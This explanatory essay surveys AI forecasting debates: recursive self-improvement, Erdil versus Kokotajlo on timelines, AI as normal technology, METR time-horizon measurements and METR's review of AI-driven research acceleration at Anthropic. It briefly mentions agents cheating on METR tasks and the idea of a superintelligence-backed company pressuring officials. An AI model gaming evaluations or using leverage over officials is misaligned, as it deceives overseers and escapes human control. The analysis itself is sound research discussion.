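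Self-improvement might also be limited to some abilities. An AI could keep getting better at programming without getting any better at science or diplomacy. Today's models are uneven in this way. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He still expects progress in AI research to spread to other abilities, because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text, for example, and it also proved good at generating images. This argument is reasonable for methods but less convincing for skills such as video editing, which models may learn only from examples that somebody has to collect.

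The remaining obstacles are what Chalmers calls defeaters. He divides them into lack of motivation, which he thought more likely to matter, and bad circumstances, such as a shortage of resources.

### Speed bumps and accelerators since 2012

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, gave a more practical list in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), with four "speed bumps" that could delay AI and seven "accelerators" that could bring it sooner. Enough time has passed to check both against what has happened since.

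Moore's law has partly ended. Manufacturers still fit more transistors onto each chip, but more slowly and at greater cost than in 2012. AI companies have made up for this by buying far more chips, which they can keep doing only as long as they have enough money and electricity.

*Depletion of low-hanging fruit* means that easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort. Hardly anyone now disputes this, and even the AI Futures Model, which forecasts short timelines, accounts for it.

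*Societal collapse* has not happened. The nearest thing to a test was the covid-19 pandemic, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of it.

*Disinclination*, the possibility that people will choose not to build AI or will prevent others from doing so, was mostly hypothetical in 2012 but no longer is. The podcaster Liron Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* links to a letter from employees of AI companies about pacing development and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second part on what he thinks AI legislation should contain. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill to ban superintelligence, which The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* lists among its references.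 These documents are evidence that attitudes are changing, but not yet that development has been delayed.

Nearly all the accelerators have arrived. *More hardware* is the clearest example. For *better algorithms*, Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed to chess, where a program in 2003 matched the world champion with a hundredth of the computing power that IBM's Deep Blue used in 1997. Language models have since made similar gains in efficiency. *Massive datasets* have mattered even more than the two writers could have known. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

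*Progress in psychology and neuroscience* is the exception, because advances in brain research have contributed little to language models. *Accelerated science* meant more scientists, especially in countries such as China and India, with better tools. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, now develop advanced models, and AI has become the most important new tool in AI research. *Economic incentive* has grown so much that the AI Futures Project uses AI companies' revenue to forecast an Automated Coder. *First-mover incentives*, the advantages of building AI before anyone else, work against disinclination. China rejected Amodei's call to slow down, which included a caveat about China.

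These lists contain more accelerators than obstacles, and AI has come much sooner than Allen expected. But counting them is a poor way to predict progress, because if progress needs several things at once, a shortage of one can hold it back even when the others are abundant.

### Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the most developed argument of this kind. He debated Kokotajlo on the podcast of 27 November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

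If such an explosion would soon lead to full automation, Erdil's numbers imply roughly a 30% chance of full automation between 2029 and 2040 and a 50% chance that it comes later. His forecast is so spread out that "2040" is a poor summary of it. A person who holds it should still plan for a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years.

Erdil used to think AI would need 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Matthew Barnett, his colleague at Epoch AI, expected 10 to 15, according to a *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. The two discussed Erdil's forecasts in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. Erdil's reasons included Moravec's paradox, the observation that the hardest tasks for machines are those people do without thinking, such as moving around a cluttered room or noticing that a plan makes no sense. Agency, the ability to pursue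 a goal through a long series of unplanned steps, seemed to him to be one of these tasks. Feats in mathematics or programming could therefore make AI seem much closer to replacing workers than it was.

By 2025 he had left to found Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. The company aims to automate all work. He told Patel that year that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier. Erdil has since moved to 2040 for full automation, which sounds harder than automating remote work alone, so his timeline has probably shortened by more than five years. His critics can fairly ask whether he will move again. His revisions toward earlier dates are evidence that he underestimated AI, but we can't infer from them how much further he should move.

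Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes both men as doubting that an intelligence explosion was plausible but expecting the economy to eventually double every year or two. They compared talk of one to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam power did multiply, but Britain also needed better farming, transport, finance and law, and each of these made the others more useful.

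Economists call such inputs complementary, and they limit a runaway. Suppose a project has ten stages of equal length, and AI makes nine of them a hundred times faster. The project now takes as long as 1.09 of the old stages, so it runs about nine times faster. Making those nine stages a million times faster barely helps, because the total speedup can't exceed ten unless the tenth stage also gets faster.

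Erdil applies this reasoning to the software-only singularity, in which better AIs improve their successors with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. For an explosion, the loop must run through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and produce something like ten years of progress in six months, a pace of 20x. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution at Anthropic in November 2026 was about 1.7x, so it would have to grow nearly twelvefold while chips stayed fixed and real data roughly fixed. Erdil gives such an explosion a 10–20% chance within three years and calls this his biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo.

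The historical record gives this view some support. Over the past decade, AI companies added chips, data, money and researchers at the same time, so we can't tell from their results how fast progress would go if only the number of researchers grew. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss one way that adding only researchers might disappoint. Some of the best ideas pay off only at large scale, such as the transformer and the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. Automated researchers who can run only small experiments might test such an idea, see no benefit and discard it. Tillman and Davidson also discuss how far software could improve. One estimate, based on a formula for balancing a model's size against its training data, implies that an ideal brain would be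 the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, which Tillman doubts.

### Kokotajlo's answer

Kokotajlo did not deny that today's AIs have serious weaknesses, but he expects AI research to be automated before those weaknesses are overcome. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and may come in 2028 or 2029. Progress will probably then accelerate a great deal, and he expects weaknesses such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" as the automated researchers work on them. The result would be AIs that learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

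This reply is strong when a better idea would remove the shortage. An AI that learned from examples as quickly as a person does would need fewer of them, so real data would stop being a bottleneck. The reply is much weaker about chips, because better ideas can get more out of existing chips but can't produce more of them. It also depends on AIs being able to automate AI research while they still have the weaknesses that the automation is supposed to fix. Erdil can question that assumption and still accept everything Kokotajlo says about what happens after automation.

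Patel gives the best support for the step, arguing that AI research is unusually easy to check. Developers can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters a new video game, or how many open problems in mathematics it solves. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that defining such measures and building the data and exercises behind them is most of the work of making AI. Patel replies that, in his study of pre-training, the data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, and machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other subject. An AI that replaced those researchers could presumably do the same. But the study doesn't cover the later stages of training, where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. According to Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI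 progress (Dec 2025)*, a chain of companies builds exercises for such skills.

In that essay Patel agreed with Erdil, at least about the next few years. He asked why AI companies would need to train models in one skill after another if they were close to a machine that learns like a person. He still thinks that models lack this ability and that this makes them less useful in ordinary jobs. But he has changed his mind about whether the lack matters for AI research, and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

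Both debaters think a 20% chance and a 50% chance are not very far apart, and that either one calls for a serious plan. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AIs that year that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

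## The view that AI will spread like earlier technologies

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about when AI will be able to replace human experts, but both treat that date as the one to forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it matters much less than forecasters assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025), they argue that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity and computers did, even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, with benefits and harms that come when people use it. They don't mean that it is minor, since they put electricity in the same class. If they are right, a forecaster could correctly predict the year of the first superhuman machine and still be wrong by decades about when ordinary life changes.

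### From a better model to a changed economy

Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits slowly adapt to them. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists a measure of progress and the factors that limit speed for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
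|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much professionals gain | Products are less reliable than demonstrations suggest |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety worries |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

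Benchmarks therefore measure only the methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain what limits the speed of developing applications by comparing AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which better technology produced better data, which improved the technology further. AlphaZero trained in hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill somebody, so companies could expand their tests only gradually. Much of the knowledge inside organisations is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry or even each firm. Cotra, debating Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, summarised his point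 as two delays, one from waiting for real-world data and the other because people may not want to be guinea pigs.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. The hospital-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly been given the answer. In earlier work, Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as insurance and criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

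Kapoor and Narayanan expect adaptation to take longest, and their main evidence is the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also rebuilt factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. They had to learn this by trial and error, industry by industry. Better motors would not have sped up that learning, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the same is true of better AI.

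### The slowest sector and the whole economy

Economists reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI has a particular weakness. The kind of bottleneck that Erdil argues limits AI research can also limit an entire economy. *AI anxiety* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarises the economist Charles Jones's version, in which the narrowest pipe in a system determines the flow. If power supply, regulatory approval or human decisions don't speed up, faster coding and drafting can raise output only so far.

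Suppose people always consume two services in equal amounts, and half of all workers produce each. AI then makes workers in one service ten times as productive. The economy can produce its old output with 55% of its workers, so output can rise to about 1.8 times its old level. A further tenfold improvement raises output by only 9% and leaves 99% of workers in the service that AI didn't improve. Even infinite productivity in the improved service would only double the original output. Economists call this shift of spending and labour towards work that is hard to automate the Baumol effect, and they expect it to increase the share going to health care, education and services that people want in person.

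The example is extreme because it ignores people switching to the cheaper service, which would make the gain larger. The argument also holds only if some work remains hard to automate. If AI could do every job, with robots for the physical ones, no labour-intensive sector would hold back the rest, although construction and permits could still take time.

Productivity gains also lag behind spending. Firms have to pay for data systems, new procedures and training before they benefit, so a new technology can reduce measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. For example, according to Mint (2026), productivity growth disappointed for years after personal computers became widespread, and much of the American revival in the 1990s came from retailers that used computers to reorganise logistics and stock.

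### Adoption and productivity up to 2026

AI has spread quickly. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of American employees used it at work, double the share in 2023, and it reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five. At one elite college, 80% of students adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, which *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) attributes partly to its being free and running on devices students already owned. But use is uneven across sectors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 18% in the American information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

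Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the number of users is a poor measure of diffusion. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Comparisons with the personal computer also leave out the high price of a computer. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

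Later figures show that more people are using AI, but not yet for much of their work. A tracker cited by Mint put the share of American workers using generative AI on the job at 41% in November 2025, up ten points from a year earlier. The share of working hours involving it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. Fewer than one in five businesses had adopted AI by February 2026, according to *AI anxiety*. A study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and others, also cited by Mint, found that executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week and that nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity.

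American productivity grew by an estimated 1.9% in 2025, just under its long-run average of about 2%. Mint calculated that AI could explain roughly 0.25–0.5 percentage points of that growth. It multiplied the average gains of 15–30% that studies of real workplaces find on tasks where people use AI by the extra 1.6% of working hours spent using it. Even this estimate is probably too high, since workers may not use the saved time productively. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found underlying productivity gains close to zero once it excluded the effect of the investment boom, much of which is spending on data centres.

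These numbers show that AI had not transformed the American economy by the end of 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about the future. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), fast uptake with no visible effect on the whole economy could mean either that integration is slow or that the economy is in the early part of a J-curve. Most of the productivity data also comes from before AI agents were widely used. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, Imas says he thinks it is too early for tools such as Claude Code to show up in the statistics.

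### AI companies as their own first customers

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI Futures Project argues that they look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently measured different things, and neither is good evidence of how much doctors rely on the answers.

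The group's more important argument is that AI companies themselves can adopt AI quickly, because they face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone and can use a new model as soon as it works. Slow adoption by farms and law firms therefore need not delay an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory. Anthropic's experience supports this, since Claude came to write most of the company's code in little more than a year, whereas factories needed decades to adapt to electricity. The AI Futures Project expects that a company with superintelligence could use it to remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

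Kapoor and Narayanan answer that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. According to *Lab vs. Life*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts, the underlying disagreement is that researchers in *AI 2027* develop superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan think progress depends on repeated contact with real users.

How much contact with the real world AI needs depends on how efficiently it learns. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades spent on self-driving cars may reflect how many examples today's AI needs rather than a permanent limit. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a single breakthrough would make AI learn efficiently in every setting. The teenagers' example shows that faster learning is possible, but not that automated researchers will soon discover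 how to achieve it. Even an AI that learned quickly would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that self-improvement is close, partly because expert reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents wrote in a 2026 test described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind. The framework is therefore a poor argument against a runaway, since its own advocates would revise it if one happened.

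Slow diffusion does not protect against every danger either. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it, and they rely on stronger defences in society to limit the damage.

### The diffusion gap

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, defines the diffusion gap as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He doesn't think longer estimates mean much, because by then other changes would have made the concept obsolete.

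Alexander starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies selling it, so he halves that to about 10 years. It could take less time because a company adopting computers had to hire technicians and security experts, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could install itself and train the staff. Regulation could make it take longer, which Alexander calls a very strong argument. But he notes that regulation delayed even the driverless taxi company Waymo by only about five years, and he expects AI to prove itself first in jobs that need no government approval.

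He compares this with a "superhuman gap", the time from the same starting point to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. His median for that gap is four years, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. The two gaps are linked because superhuman AI might speed up its own adoption. If AGI arrived in 2034, his median date, and his estimates for both gaps proved right, AI would become superhuman in about 2038 and do half of knowledge work in 2044.

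### Where the three views predict different things

The three views differ most clearly about the years after AI matches the best human experts. People who expect a runaway think the wider economy will change soon afterwards. Sceptics such as Erdil expect AI to reach that level late, but expect very fast growth once it does. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fairly ordinary productivity growth for many years even if AI becomes highly capable tomorrow, with the effects reaching different industries at different times. AI's mathematical proofs in 2026, alongside slow gains in business, look like the start of such a period of ordinary growth. But people who expect a runaway also predict a short delay before the economy changes, so only the length of the delay can distinguish the views.

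If AI spreads like earlier technologies, news about models should barely change a forecast of its economic effects. Kapoor and Narayanan found it strange that interest in their essay rose when GPT-5 disappointed people, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. Likewise, they don't regard a breakthrough as evidence against their view.

They also expect people to keep working, increasingly by specifying what AI should do and checking it. Narayanan's main example is radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Narayanan notes that projections show the profession growing for decades, even though nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Across the wider workforce, SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen slightly less among the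 workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.85).

Kapoor and Narayanan have given few dates and no probabilities, which makes their view hard to test. They told the *AI 2027* forecasters that 2027 would look much like 2025. Their most specific prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations let machines far outperform people. Mathematics has already turned out to be more like chess than their general claim suggests. If AI reliably beat teams of expert forecasters at predicting elections, that would be much stronger evidence against their view than another benchmark record.

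## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast doesn't depend on the speed of AI research, but the other two views do. A runaway is much more plausible if progress has accelerated because AI is doing the research than if the speedup came from a new training method or extra chips. Public measurements show fairly clearly that progress sped up around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The claim that AI is now speeding up its own development depends mostly on an investigation inside one company, and most of the evidence is secret.

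### Time horizons since 2023

To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

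The curve doesn't show how uneven performance can be on tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's first measurements, published in March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. Early in 2026 METR released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time depends on which models the trend includes:

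| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older measurements reused for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Seven months is thus an average over a period in which the doubling time was falling. Since 2023 it has been a little over four months, and since 2024 about three. We would expect this if progress had sped up, but the measurements have three weaknesses.

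The measured rate of progress depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, although the models were largely the same. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57% and GPT-5's rose 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

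METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. These tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, and the results for those models are imprecise. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is about two doublings above the bottom, or nine months of progress at the rate since 2023.

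The tasks have also become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR had too few failures to put an upper limit on its ability. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact. Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements beyond that point unreliable. Time horizons are therefore good evidence of acceleration up to 2025, but they can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026.

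### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

The post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and raised the possibility that METR's choice of coding tasks had produced the speedup. It checked this against Epoch AI's capability index and found that the index had also begun to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress has sped up by comparing eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted them to the early part of each data set, measured their errors over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process.

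Epoch AI ran the test on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code. It found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in the first three. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted those three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

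This is a change from one steady rate to a faster one, and a steady rate never produces a runaway. But several curves that keep bending upwards fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not rule out continuing acceleration.

AI can hardly have been the main cause of a speedup that began in 2024, because Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until February 2025. Around the time of the speedup, companies gave models more computing power for each answer, used much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and had models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI couldn't separate the effects of these changes, which all came within a few months.

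WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models taking it get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. Still, the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

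### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated from Epoch AI's index that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, though it said the boost might be temporary. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the strong results on agent tasks were a single data point and might come from an unusually large, unsustainable increase in training compute. Outsiders could not check this because they didn't know how much compute Anthropic had used.

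Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Passages of METR's report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz list the data they saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and past gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

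The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The result depends on what goes into the comparison:

| Basis of the estimate | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
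| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its old rate, in one year. At the low end of the range, 1.1x, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

The answer depends largely on whether unreleased models are counted. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three of them, which the report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks that explanation fails once the internal models are included. Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, had already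 reported a speedup of at least 1.5x with Claude Opus 5.5 and then 1.7x with Haiku 5.5. METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The index may also miss the kind of progress that matters most here. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI than Mythos 5, about a month's progress. But it did far better than earlier models on a test of whether AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it a full set of general skills. If so, a company could speed up its research considerably while its index score barely moved.

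### How much of the speedup METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it calls this figure substantially uncertain. The figure applies to the pace of progress in October 2026. AI's share of the whole year's extra progress was probably lower, because METR thinks other factors probably had a large effect when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The public part of the argument mainly rules out other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, although METR found them hard to interpret. Employees said that AI mostly worked as an assistant and could not yet make the most important contributions to model training without people, but they saw "signs of life" that it soon might. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing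 power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns at the start that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with the full report might not agree with the 80% figure.

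Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, though a company that only wanted to protect a commercial advantage would give it too. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate report from Anthropic within weeks.

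METR disclosed two other facts that bear on its independence. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also said it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. Neither fact is a reason to think the numbers are wrong, but as METR acknowledges, the public is trusting the judgement of a small group.

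The difference between "nearly twice" and "twice" mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report called a speedup above 2x plausible, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

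### Other explanations for a doubling

The best reason for doubt is that OpenAI, a competitor, reported a speedup of about 1.2x on a similar index, with its models gaining 16.4 points a year, up from 14. If Anthropic had also started from 14 points a year, a 1.9x pace would mean about 27. OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily too, so if AI help were enough to double the pace, we would expect a larger speedup there. Anthropic may have had better internal models, used them better, or had more room to improve.

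A company that is behind can advance quickly by adopting methods that others have shown to work, but it loses this advantage when it catches up. Todd argues that Anthropic's unusually fast revenue growth might slow to the rate of the whole field for this reason, now that it has drawn level with OpenAI. The same could be true of capabilities. METR's comparison across all developers, which gives only 1.4x, fits this explanation. METR also offered two others, that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Catching up could not explain gains Anthropic made after taking the lead, which is why the unreleased models are so important.

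The comparison period may also exaggerate the change. METR measured the earlier rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes months before reasoning models were common. If Epoch AI is right that the trend became steeper when those models arrived, an average over the whole period understates how fast Anthropic was progressing by the end of it. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

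Other sceptics point to Anthropic's rising inputs. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, reports critics' objection that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its capabilities. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have also argued from rising inputs. If a company triples its research inputs and its progress doubles, each unit of input produces a third less progress than before, which looks like diminishing returns rather than a self-reinforcing loop.

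METR's finding about training compute only partly answers this. Anthropic could have spent much more on chips for experiments, or on running AI agents, without speeding up the growth of its training runs. The contributions of computing power and AI are also hard to separate at a company that uses thousands of AI agents, because the agents run on chips. So the sceptics and METR could both be right, if AI caused the doubling but the doubling was too expensive to repeat. Whether each unit of input is producing less matters more for predicting the future pace than for explaining the past year.

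The economist Robin Hanson lists other possibilities in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*: a one-time jump, benchmarks that models have nearly maxed out, companies training for the metrics, or a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. METR agrees that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The shift towards reinforcement learning is a serious possibility, since it could speed up progress without increasing the growth of total compute. METR had data on the compute used for each kind of training and presumably considered this when it settled on 80%, but outsiders can't see how.

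Hanson also points out that software engineers' total wages have not noticeably risen, though economists would expect them to if AI had made engineers much more productive. That prediction assumes that demand for software grows a lot when it becomes cheaper to make. The wage evidence also covers all programmers, whereas METR was studying a single company with exceptional access to AI.

### What happened when METR timed developers

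The most direct way to test whether AI makes people faster is to choose at random which tasks they can use it on. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They took 19% longer when they could use AI.

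That result comes from tools that are now out of date and from people working on software they already knew thoroughly, which leaves an assistant less to add. It is still useful as evidence about self-reports, because skilled people judging work they had just done were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with more developers, and in February 2026 it reported that the method was becoming unreliable. Developers from the original group now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the experiment tended to miss the work on which AI helps most. METR thought the true speedup was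 probably larger than it had measured, but could not say by how much.

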